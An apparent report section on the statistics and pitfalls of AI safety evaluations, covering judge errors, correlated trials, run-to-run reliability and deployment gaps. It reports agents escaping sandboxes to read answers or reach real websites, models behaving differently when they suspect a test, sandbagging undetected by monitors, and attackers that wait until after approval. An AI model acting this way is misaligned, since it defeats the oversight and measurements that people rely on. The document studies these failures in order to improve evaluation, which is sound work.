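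In a testbed, an evaluator can estimate q₁ by running the procedure on a system known to be vulnerable, such as one of DARPA's "test dummies". Kaur notes that AI laboratories routinely build reference models with a known dangerous capability but almost never report how often their tests detect it. Estimating q₀ is harder because the evaluator has to be sure that the reference system is safe. An email agent that can't send email can't leak codes by email, but it is too unlike a working agent to be a good reference.

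If a red teamer sends 100 messages, revising each based on the last reply, the evaluator has to count them as one trial. Counting them separately would make one unsuccessful campaign look like 100. A second trial has to start over with a different person or random seed and no notes from the first.

### What one failure refutes

Suppose an evaluator finds a hidden instruction that makes the email agent send out a security code, and it works again on a second run. If the developer claimed that the agent cannot leak codes, the claim is false, even after thousands of clean trials. The developer's only defence is that the test was wrong, perhaps because of a scoring bug. Kaur gives the likelihood ratio as 1/ε, where ε is the probability of such a false alarm, so a 1% chance of error gives a ratio of 100 in favour of the agent being able to leak codes.

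A clean result is weak evidence that the agent cannot leak codes, because the test would probably have missed a rare failure.

One failure is compatible with the claim that the agent rarely leaks codes. With one failure in 520 trials, the 95% upper limit on the leak rate is about 0.9%, so the test still supports a claim of "fewer than 1%". At a rate of 1%, we would expect about five failures, and a single failure is about 6.7 times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%. Among lower rates, however, a single failure can favor the higher one. It is 1.54 times as likely at 0.1% as at 0.05%.

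Kaur says that at a 1% failure rate a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. The arithmetic is correct, and both results favour the lower rate, but readers may take the comparison to mean that they conflict.

These calculations need a denominator, the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe some red teaming as an "existence proof", a search for examples of bad behaviour without measuring how common it is. If the red team found a failure after an unknown number of attempts, or by searching where failures seemed likely, it has shown that the agent can fail but not how often.

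### Trials that are not independent

All the sample sizes above assume independent trials, and benchmark items often aren't. If 520 prompts consist of 52 requests in ten wordings each, a model that refuses one wording will tend to refuse the other nine. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts count as about 274 independent ones. With m = 25 and the same correlation, the same 520 prompts count as about 153, and the upper limit rises from 0.57% to roughly 1.9%. This method is approximate, and for a formal interval Kaur recommends a model that includes the correlation directly.

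Removing near-duplicates helps only partly. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, used a program to compare the wording of AdvBench's requests and kept 491 of them. Such a program can miss duplicates that are worded differently, such as two requests for the same bomb instructions.

What counts as one trial can greatly change a result. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) checked an evaluation method for false alarms and found none in 20 independent components, which puts an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Counting the components separately under different conditions gives 0 out of 54 from the same data, and a limit of 5.4%. The paper bases its claim on the 20 independent components.

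Repeated runs of the same prompt cause a similar problem. Kaur's example is the 2023 model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among those 1,640. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which matters more to users because they receive individual responses.

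### Errors by the judge

A judge that misses failures can make a bad result look clean. If the judge catches a share s of failures, the rule of three limits only the rate of caught failures, s·p, so the limit on the true failure rate p becomes 3/(s·n) for n prompts. For 520 clean prompts, a judge that catches 80% of failures raises the limit from 0.57% to 0.72%, and one that catches 10% raises it to 5.7%.

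Judges also raise false alarms, and the two kinds of error can make equally safe systems look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

measured attack success rate = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

where α is the true rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of unsuccessful attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, attacks succeed half of the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. Yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second.

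Real judges make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite researchers whose judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this error with other models.

An evaluator who has checked the judge against human labels, separately for each system, can correct the measured rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

In the example, (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 both give 50%. The error rates are estimates, so the corrected figure needs a wider interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) provides tests that correct for a judge's bias, and calls running statistical tests on raw judge scores the most dangerous common choice.

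### These items, or items of this kind

People may use a model's 80% score on a benchmark to describe its accuracy on those questions or on all questions of that kind. In AI 800-3, its February 2026 report on statistical models for evaluation, NIST calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy.

Suppose a model always gets the same 80 questions right on a 100-question benchmark. Its benchmark accuracy is certain to be 80%, but another 100 questions of the same kind might include 15 or 25 that it can't answer. The standard error of its generalized accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 72% to 88%, no matter how many times the same questions are run.

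Now suppose that the model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly on any run. Its score will vary from run to run, and repeating the questions improves both estimates. With n questions and k runs of each, the variances are

benchmark accuracy: W/(nk)

generalized accuracy: B/n + W/(nk)

where W is the average variance between runs of the same question, and B is the variance between questions in the model's chance of success. More runs reduce only the terms with W, while more questions reduce everything.

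Many evaluators calculate one standard error from the spread of the question scores and use it for both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. According to NIST's *New Report*, the agency's announcement of AI 800-3, the resulting intervals are valid for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

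NIST tried its methods on 22 AI models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. It used generalized linear mixed models, which jointly estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. The mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than the usual methods, but they depend on more assumptions about the data.

The analysis also found differences between tasks with similar average scores. A set of the models scored about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on word problems about simple tables and one on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the models were more consistent across repeated trials of the same question, but their results varied more between questions. An evaluator with money for more testing would therefore gain relatively more from adding new questions to the table task than to the logic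 task.

Likewise, a model that refuses all 520 AdvBench requests has certainly refused each of them once, but the 0.57% limit holds for requests of that kind in general only if the 520 are like a random sample of them. The result also doesn't show whether real users and attackers send such requests.

### Reliability across runs

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much a score can change by chance alone. Coding agents ran ten times on the same 500 tasks in each of several setups, 60,000 attempts in total. Within a setup, the best run beat the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then led to different solutions. A developer who tests each version once could easily mistake a lucky run for a 2-point improvement.

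An average success rate can also hide how inconsistently an agent solves the same task. One of the agents solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average run. Over five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time.

Refusals vary in the same way. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, using 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, the judge's label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of requests, for example from refusal to partial compliance. The judge caused some of these changes, and larger models may be more consistent. Still, one refusal is weak evidence that a model will refuse the same request next time, which matters if an attacker can repeat it. The rule of three is still valid with one run per request, because p is then an average over both requests and runs.

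Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to NIST's draft guide on benchmarks, argues that evaluators should measure consistency separately from accuracy. Suppose agent A always completes the same 70 of 100 tasks, and agent B has a 70% chance of completing each one. Both have an accuracy of 70%, but A's user can learn which tasks to give to someone else, while B's user can't tell in advance which attempts will fail.

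The study behind the comment is by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They measure outcome consistency as

C = (1/T)·Σ(2p̂ₜ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and p̂ₜ is the share of runs in which the agent completes task t. Agent A scores 1, because each p̂ₜ is 0 or 1. With many runs, agent B scores (2 × 0.7 − 1)², or 0.16. The researchers ran each task only five times, and chance would then raise B's expected score to about 0.33, so their figures probably flatter inconsistent agents.

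Even so, they found low outcome consistency in all 15 models they tested, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Overall reliability also covers the effects of rewording or faulty tools, and how well an agent's confidence matches its results. It improved only slightly over the period, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, and almost not at all on GAIA, which tests general assistants.

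Faulty items can distort these measures too. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26. Without the faulty tasks, nearly all the agents looked better at predicting their own success, because a wrong answer key makes an agent that is confident and right look overconfident. But 26 tasks are a small sample, and Rabanser and colleagues used only one set of agent software for each benchmark.

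The study also leaves out deliberate attacks, where consistency can be a disadvantage. If agent A always obeys the same few malicious emails, its developer can find and fix those cases, but until then an attacker who discovers one can use it repeatedly.

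## When the model recognises or exploits the test

The statistics of a clean result depend on the assumptions that a model that passes an item has done the task and that it would behave the same way outside the test. A capable model can break the first assumption by getting hold of the answer instead of working it out, and the second by behaving differently because it suspects a test. Running more trials doesn't solve either problem, since the same thing can happen in every trial.

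### Passing without doing the task

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented benchmark, BrokenBench, to illustrate the first problem. The benchmark gives an agent a set of programs inside isolated containers, each program with a known security flaw. The agent has to identify the type of flaw in each program, locate it and show that an attacker could use it. The correct answers are stored on the host computer, outside the containers. In the example, the agent discovers that its container isn't fully sealed, reads the answers and gets full marks without analysing any of the programs.

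An agent that found every flaw honestly would get the same score. The cheating agent has shown skill at breaking out of a container, which may well worry the evaluator more, but BrokenBench's score is meant to measure a different skill.

Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that the test environment must be more secure than the target. For example, if an agent's container runs on an ordinary Linux machine, breaking out may be easier than the assigned task of finding a subtle flaw in a thoroughly checked encryption library. This requirement becomes harder to meet as evaluators choose tougher targets. It also becomes harder as agents improve, because the skills that help an agent pass a security test also help it cheat.

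Current benchmarks rely almost entirely on what Abdelnabi and colleagues call inner protections, the model's trained tendency to do a task as intended. Outer protections are barriers in the environment, such as storing the answers where the agent can't access them. A test of how well an agent attacks systems can hardly rely on inner protections, because it requires the agent to be willing to attack.

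Real benchmarks have the same weakness. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite an audit in which agents could exploit two benchmarks 100% of the time: SWE-bench, a widely used test of software repair, and Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Some of the agents had instructions that encouraged cheating, so the figure is better evidence that the loopholes existed than of how often models use them unprompted. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test called ExploitGym left their isolated environment and looked for answers in the datasets of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

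An agent can also earn an undeserved point by accident. In another BrokenBench example, the agent writes its own testing tool, a bug makes the tool crash, and the agent blames the program it is examining. The grader checks only whether something crashed, so it credits the agent with finding a flaw in that program.

Evaluators who find that an agent cheated still don't know what it could have done honestly. Suppose an agent passes 65 of 100 tasks, and a review shows that it took a shortcut on 50 of them and did the other 15 honestly. Its true score is 15% if it could have done none of the 50 without the shortcut, and 65% if it could have done them all. Dropping those 50 tasks and reporting 15 out of the remaining 50, or 30%, is fair only if the agent took shortcuts on easy and hard tasks alike, and it may have taken them mostly on hard ones. It is better to close the loophole and run the tasks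 again.

### Suspecting a test

A model that does the task itself can still spoil the measurement if it behaves differently when it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A Chinese news story about the research, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), repeats the figure and adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

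The 96% figure doesn't measure whether Mythos 5.2 behaved differently as a result. A model can consider the possibility of a test and dismiss it, or conclude that it is being tested and still act as it otherwise would.

Some invented numbers show what is missing. Let w be the share of runs in which a model suspects a test, s its rate of harmful actions when it does, and u its rate when it doesn't. The measured rate is then

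w·s + (1 − w)·u

Suppose two models each suspect a test in 96% of test runs. The first takes harmful actions 2.7% of the time whether or not it suspects a test, so its measured rate is 2.7%. The second takes harmful actions 2% of the time when it suspects a test and 20% of the time when it doesn't, so its measured rate is 0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 20%, which is also about 2.7%. In ordinary use, where the models might suspect a test only 5% of the time, the first would still have a rate of 2.7%, but the second would have a rate of about 19%.

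To separate these cases reliably, an evaluator needs to run the same model on the same tasks with and without the features that give the test away, and compare the rates. Comparing the runs in which the model suspected a test with the others is unreliable, because the others make up only 4% of the runs and probably involve different tasks, since a model is more likely to suspect a test when the situation looks contrived.

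*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a simple test using a honeypot, an environment that tempts the model with an obvious way to cheat. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs, compared with 34% without the line. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and tried only one cue on these models, and peralice calls it very tentative.

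Across a larger set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time. The next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated about 30% of the time. But Fable 5.2 also cheated when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task with loopholes in its scoring. Peralice had the impression that the two models exploit weak graders to a similar degree. If that is right, a buyer who saw only the honeypot scores would greatly overestimate the difference in honesty between them.

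Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), published by OpenAI, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The agents were doing long tasks in which they came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six made the right decision less often in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

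Hsu and Arnesen then changed what the models were told. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Success rates shifted substantially when the models were told the test's objective, in one direction if it was the true objective and in the other if it was false. An agent that thinks a test measures persistence, for example, might push past a warning that it would heed in an ordinary job. The result is convenient for a developer, and it depends on how closely the real situations matched the test ones. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a model's guess about a test's purpose can matter more than whether it recognises the test.

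The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't necessarily conflict. A line about a benchmark of "agent behaviour" also gives a clue to the objective, which might partly explain why Fable 5.2 cheated less.

Adding a cue also changes little if the model already suspects a test in 96% of cases. The versions with and without the cue may then give the same result, even though the model would behave differently in real use. The evaluator has to remove cues until the model suspects a test less often, which is much harder than adding a sentence.

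Anthropic has tried to measure the link between suspicion and behaviour using the model's internal states. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with tools for reading those states examined each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice. 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% of Opus 5.5's. These figures can't be compared with the 96%, which counts mere consideration. cheema objects that the system card (Anthropic's published account of the model's tests) gives little or no estimate of how much the choices changed, or whether they changed for better or worse.

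Readings of a model's internal states matter because the model may recognise a test without any sign of this in its written output. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Realism and its costs

Models can recognise or exploit benchmarks and testbeds in different ways. A benchmark has a fixed format that a model can learn to recognise, and its answers may leak into training data or onto websites that the agent can search. Abdelnabi and colleagues mention agents on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, that recognised the test after processing about 30 million tokens (word fragments) and then searched for its specification. But a model taking a multiple-choice benchmark without tools has almost nothing to break into.

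Evaluators can make a testbed harder to recognise by making it more like real work and changing the details that reveal it is a test. But each tool, file and network connection that makes a simulated mailbox more convincing is another thing the agent might misuse. An agent benchmark with tools and a fixed set of tasks can be both recognised and exploited.

Live internet access is the extreme case. UK AISI gave it to agents in its cyber tests so that they would have the same tools as an attacker (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, UK AISI, 2026). Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. UK AISI paused its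 highest-risk cyber tests. By October it had tightened internet access, added monitoring during the tests and reviewed their design, and was able to resume most of its evaluations.

Even on the real internet, the model wasn't convinced that the situation was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulations for UK AISI. They found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, as in the original incident, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly.

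Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a failure, even if the developer says the model knew nobody would get hurt. This seems right, because a model that behaves this way would do real harm if it mistook a real situation for a simulated one. Hsu and Arnesen's results are still a reason not to assume that a model will behave badly as often in use as it does in a test.

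Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar cases, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around access restrictions. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company suspended live web access for its internal evaluations in October 2026. This keeps those evaluations from harming outside websites, but it also means they can't directly test how Claude behaves on them.

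### Isolation

Evaluators can prevent much of this by isolating the test environment, but they have to do it correctly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In each, Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

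Anthropic later searched its recent internal evaluations for cases where a model had escaped its sandbox, a sealed environment for running programs. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside resources where Anthropic's own sandbox tooling was in use, but it did find several configuration errors that models had used. Anthropic has also added a program that monitors for attempts to probe or escape the environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This program can limit the damage from a faulty sandbox if it detects the attempt.

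Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest testing an environment's security by instructing an agent to cheat and giving it a budget, say $10,000. If the agent can't compromise the environment within that budget, and honest agents complete the tasks for less, the scores are more likely to reflect ability. As with any adaptive attack, the result depends on the attacker's strength, so the evaluator needs to repeat the test when a stronger model becomes available.

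Isolation may also make a test easier to recognise. If an email agent can't reach any website and every link in its office is dead, it has fairly good evidence that it is being tested.

### Canaries and transcripts

Abdelnabi and colleagues propose planting canaries, which are random hidden values, in the test environment as well as in benchmark files. The canaries would sit where an honest solver has no reason to look. If one turns up in the agent's output, the agent has looked somewhere it shouldn't have, and the evaluator should not trust its score.

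A canary in an agent's output can be strong evidence that the agent cheated. Not finding one is weaker evidence that it was honest, because the agent may have found a route where nobody planted a canary, or read the answer without repeating the canary.

Reviewing transcripts, the records of what an agent wrote and did, can reveal shortcuts that nobody anticipated, but only if reviewers look at the right ones. Anthropic first scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts from cyber evaluations in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three of its four incidents. The fourth was in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those without finding another incident as severe. The search was large, but both passes could miss incidents, and the second relied on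 a model from the same family as the ones under review.

Reviewers may also learn less from each transcript than they used to. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind UK AISI's findings, that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected. For example, without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much without written reasoning could also plan a shortcut that never appears in the transcript. OpenAI also found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

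UK AISI also asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of its runs overall. If it refused equally often in that sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, so reviewing actions is still worthwhile.

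A model may also score badly on purpose. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites an OpenAI finding that Astra, when asked to underperform, could do so without alerting monitors built to detect it.

### New tasks and real ones

Regularly replacing the tasks makes leaked answers less useful. Abdelnabi and colleagues compare a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes with what people buy. BrokenBench's programs date from 2024, and by 2026 most of their flaws have published fixes, so a newer agent could score higher from memory alone.

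Changing the tasks each round makes scores from different rounds hard to compare. If last year's model scored 60% on last year's tasks and this year's model scores 66% on new ones, the new tasks may simply be easier. Running the old model on the new tasks would show whether they are, if that model is still available. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest keeping a stable set of tasks for comparison over time and adding a changing set.

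AI agents could write the new tasks cheaply, but an agent that shares the tested model's blind spots will tend to leave out the same things. Models may also recognise new tasks in an old format just as easily. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that knowing how benchmarks work can help models even on items they have never seen.

Evaluators can make a test harder to recognise by building it from real usage. For the email agent, they could start from requests that users actually made, with their consent and with private details removed, instead of tidy invented ones. They could also compare the agent's decisions in the test with its decisions in similar real cases. OpenAI has started to track this difference. If the decisions differ, something about the test is affecting the result, though the model has not necessarily recognised it.

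But removing private details can make an inbox look artificial again, and evaluators still have to simulate any tools the agent could use to do harm. Ordinary use also contains few of the situations that worry evaluators most. An evaluator who wants to know whether the agent would help steal a company's files will probably have to invent the case, and the model may recognise it as a test.

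## From test results to systems in use

Suppose an evaluator finds that the email agent leaks a security code in 0.4% of attacked tasks. The test was large enough, the judge was accurate, and the model didn't recognise the test. A firm that installs the agent will use it on other emails, with its own tools and data, over the coming year. To apply the 0.4% there, the firm has to make four assumptions:

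1. The agent will receive inputs like those in the test.
2. The firm will run the same system that the evaluator tested.
3. The attackers will be like those in the test.
4. Nothing relevant will change after the test.

### Similar inputs

Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity both by shared words and by meaning, using a neural network for the second. On both measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real prompts (0.18 against 0.057 for shared words).

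Kaur points out that a test without failures puts no limit on failures in use unless something links the test inputs to the inputs in use. The model might fail only on a kind of request that the test left out. A difference in wording between the two sets of inputs doesn't necessarily mean a different failure rate.

A test result can be misleading just because the mix of inputs in the test differs from the mix in use. Suppose the email agent leaks a code in 0.2% of attacked tasks with short emails and 10% of those with long reports. If 2% of the test tasks involve long reports, the overall rate is 0.98 × 0.2% + 0.02 × 10%, or about 0.4%. At a law firm where 30% of the tasks involve long reports, it is 0.7 × 0.2% + 0.3 × 10%, or about 3.1%. If the evaluator publishes the rate for each kind of task, customers can calculate the overall rate for their own mix, unless it includes kinds of task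 that the evaluator didn't test.

A model in use may also receive a request from the test in a different form. Kaur cites attacks that rephrase a request in the past tense, translate it or encode it, and recommends that evaluators report how consistently a model responds to such variants.

Kaur acknowledges a limit to the comparison with real prompts. The 9,089 prompts are a sample of ordinary use, while AdvBench and HarmBench were meant to imitate people with harmful aims. The benchmarks could therefore be very different from ordinary prompts and still be close to real attacks. The comparison does show that a failure rate on either benchmark isn't a failure rate for users in general.

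### The same system

In most products, the model is only one part of what the customer uses. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, is a guide to testing the whole system. Evaluators often test a model with standard benchmarks, but to test a system they have to use the product as its users do, with the same tools, filters, memory and data.

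The failures that matter are different too. A model might invent a historical fact, while a customer service chatbot built on it might invent a refund policy. An agent might process the wrong refund or report one it never made. A general benchmark doesn't contain the company's refund policy, so it can't detect these refund errors.

A product can be safer or less safe than the model it uses. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 5% of dangerous requests, and a filter blocks 90% of harmful answers. The product's rate is then 0.5%, if the filter works equally well on all harmful answers. If an attacker can get the model to answer in a code that the filter doesn't recognise, the rate for that attacker may be close to 5% again. Connecting the model to company documents and tools also gives attackers new places to plant instructions and gives the model new ways to do harm.

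Singapore AISI recommends building test cases from the product's purpose. For example, a tool that writes medical notes would be tested on summarizing conversations between clinicians and patients instead of on multiple-choice questions. The institute also recommends comparing what an agent did with what it told the user it had done.

Such tests have no universal pass mark, so the guide suggests two kinds of threshold. For failures that would be unacceptable however rarely they occurred, the developer fixes every case found and tests again. For the rest, the evaluator can compare the product with its previous version, with people doing the same job or with similar products. The first threshold is sensible but easy to misread, since a final round with no failures only sets an upper limit on the failure rate.

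System tests cost more than model tests, and their results are hard to compare between deployments. Singapore AISI lists shared reporting standards as an unmet need.

### Similar attackers

Nobody outside the AI companies can easily check how closely test attacks resemble real ones. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic and considers building one a higher priority than enlarging the existing benchmarks. *BrowseSafe++* started mostly from attacks found on live websites, but text planted on a web page may look quite different from what a criminal types into a chatbot.

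The attackers in a test may also be weaker than real ones. When CAISI's red team wrote new attacks for one model, the success rate rose from 11% to 81%, and a real attacker with enough to gain could put in similar effort. The same email agent will probably attract more determined attackers at a bank than at a primary school because there is more to gain, but both customers would see the same test report.

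### No relevant change afterwards

After a test, it is routine for the developer to update the model, for the customer to connect a new tool, or for users to find a new purpose for the product. Singapore AISI suggests keeping the pre-launch tests so that evaluators can rerun them, and deciding in advance what should trigger a reassessment. This approach works for changes that someone knows about.

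It doesn't work against an attacker who waits until testing is over. Singh (2026) calculates how much damage such an attacker can do in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*. The model itself needn't be deceptive, since the attacker might, for example, control the text that a tool returns to an agent. Singh compares the strategy to defeat devices in cars, which keep emissions low only during tests.

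The result depends on these premises:

- While the attacker is inactive, everything the evaluator can observe follows the same pattern as in a system with no attacker.
- The attacker can tell when the evaluator has approved the system, and still has access to it afterwards.
- Nobody can revoke the approval, and nobody inspects the system after it.
- The evaluator approves an unattacked system with a probability of at least 1 − γ.

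Let H be the number of uses after approval, p the probability of a failure in each use without an attack, and v the higher probability with one. An attacker who waits can then cause an expected number of additional failures of at least

H(v − p)(1 − γ)

This follows because the evaluator can't distinguish the attacked system from an unattacked one before approval, and so approves both equally often, but after approval each of the H uses fails with probability v instead of p.

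Singh illustrates the bound with a system that is used 40 times and fails 22.5% of the time without an attack and 90% of the time with one. If the evaluator approves 95% of unattacked systems, the expected number of additional failures is at least 40 × (0.9 − 0.225) × 0.95, or about 26. An unattacked system would fail about nine times in 40 uses.

The formula doesn't include the number of test trials. An evaluator who runs 10,000 trials instead of 100 gets a better estimate of how the system behaves during the test, but the bound stays the same unless the evaluator also approves fewer unattacked systems.

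Singh also tried the strategy in simulations. In a task where two robots had to cooperate, one attacker that switched on after approval caused unsafe planned movements in 34 of the 36 trials that followed. In AgentDojo's bank environment, Singh continued each of 48 approved runs for four more tasks, once with the attack on and once with it off. The attacker's goal was reached in 96 of 192 tasks with the attack and in none of 191 without it.

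In a further experiment, a language model controlled the timing of the attack without being told when approval came. It saw only an unreliable signal, which read "review" 80% of the time during the assessment and 20% of the time afterwards. On average, it put the probability that the assessment was over at 7% before approval and 74% after. It caused 2.07 violations per run, compared with 1.41 when the signal was random. When Singh counted incomplete outcomes in the least favourable way, the difference fell to 0.28 and could have been due to chance. The evidence that the attacker can tell when the assessment has ended is therefore stronger than the evidence that knowing this helps it do more harm.

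The bound's premises are hard to meet, since most companies can withdraw a product and many keep at least some logs. The bound applies most directly to a one-off certificate that customers rely on for years without further checks, where no prior test can rule out an attacker who waits.

### Watching after approval

Singh proposes a monitor that keeps counting failures after approval and permanently stops the agent once there is strong evidence that its failure rate is above a set reference rate. In 48 attacked deployments of 24 tasks each, the monitor reduced the average number of violations from 12.00 to 3.81, even though the attacker knew the rule and could see the monitor's current reading. It stopped 45 of these deployments and none of 48 without an attack.

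Part of the improvement came from the agent doing less work, as the average number of tasks it carried out fell from 24.00 to 12.21. Violations per task carried out fell from 50% to about 31%, a drop of about 38%, compared with 68% for total violations.

A simpler monitor, tuned to one suspected failure rate, allowed 4.71 violations. An attacker can exploit it by keeping failures frequent but just below the level that triggers it. The better monitor checks for many possible failure rates at once. With it, the worst-case number of failures above the reference rate grows roughly with the square root of the number of uses. A hundred times as many uses would allow somewhat more than ten times as many such failures, instead of a hundred times.

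This guarantee has gaps. If the reference rate is higher than the system's normal failure rate, an attacker can keep adding failures up to the reference rate with little risk of setting off the alarm. The monitor also counts only detected failures, so the unnoticed theft of a security code doesn't bring the alarm any closer. And if a single failure would be disastrous, an alarm that goes off only after several comes too late.

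Singh notes that NIST's framework for managing AI risks calls for monitoring after deployment, and Article 72 of the EU's AI Act will require it from providers of high-risk systems.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

Evaluators can check some of these assumptions before launch by letting ordinary people use the product. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a NIST pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application did one or more of three jobs: discussing a TV series without spoilers, planning meals around a person's dietary needs, or planning a trip.

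NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document* calls the programme a "three-level testbed". In model testing, an engineer runs a fixed set of prompts to confirm that the application does what its developer claims. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people ask it for something they might want, such as a recipe that fits their diet. Annotators then assess the conversations, and the red teamers and field testers fill in questionnaires. NIST converts all of this to a risk score from 0 to 10, where higher is worse.

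NIST (2025) published these scores for three of the applications:

| Testing level | Trip planner | TV spoilers | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each is a different application doing a different job. Within each column, though, the results clearly differ between levels. The trip planner and the TV application did worse with field testers than the fixed prompts alone would suggest, and the meal planner did much better.

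*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) offers three possible explanations for the meal planner's scores. Users may have missed problems that the annotators spotted, the model may handle automated single prompts badly, or the prompts may not have resembled real use. The last explanation seems plausible, since all eight prompts were about burgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, and one asked for them "the more raw, the better".

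Users' leniency can't be the whole explanation, because the annotators also assessed the field conversations. On four of the five questions they answered at both levels, they scored the meal planner better in field testing. For basic functionality, its risk score was 9.00 with the fixed prompts and 1.88 in the field.

The pilot was small, however. The analysis by Greenberg and colleagues covers 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 annotated sessions, and the scores have no margins of error. The conversations were also hard to judge. Annotators answered "unable to determine" 111 times out of 741 when asked whether an application had broken its rules.

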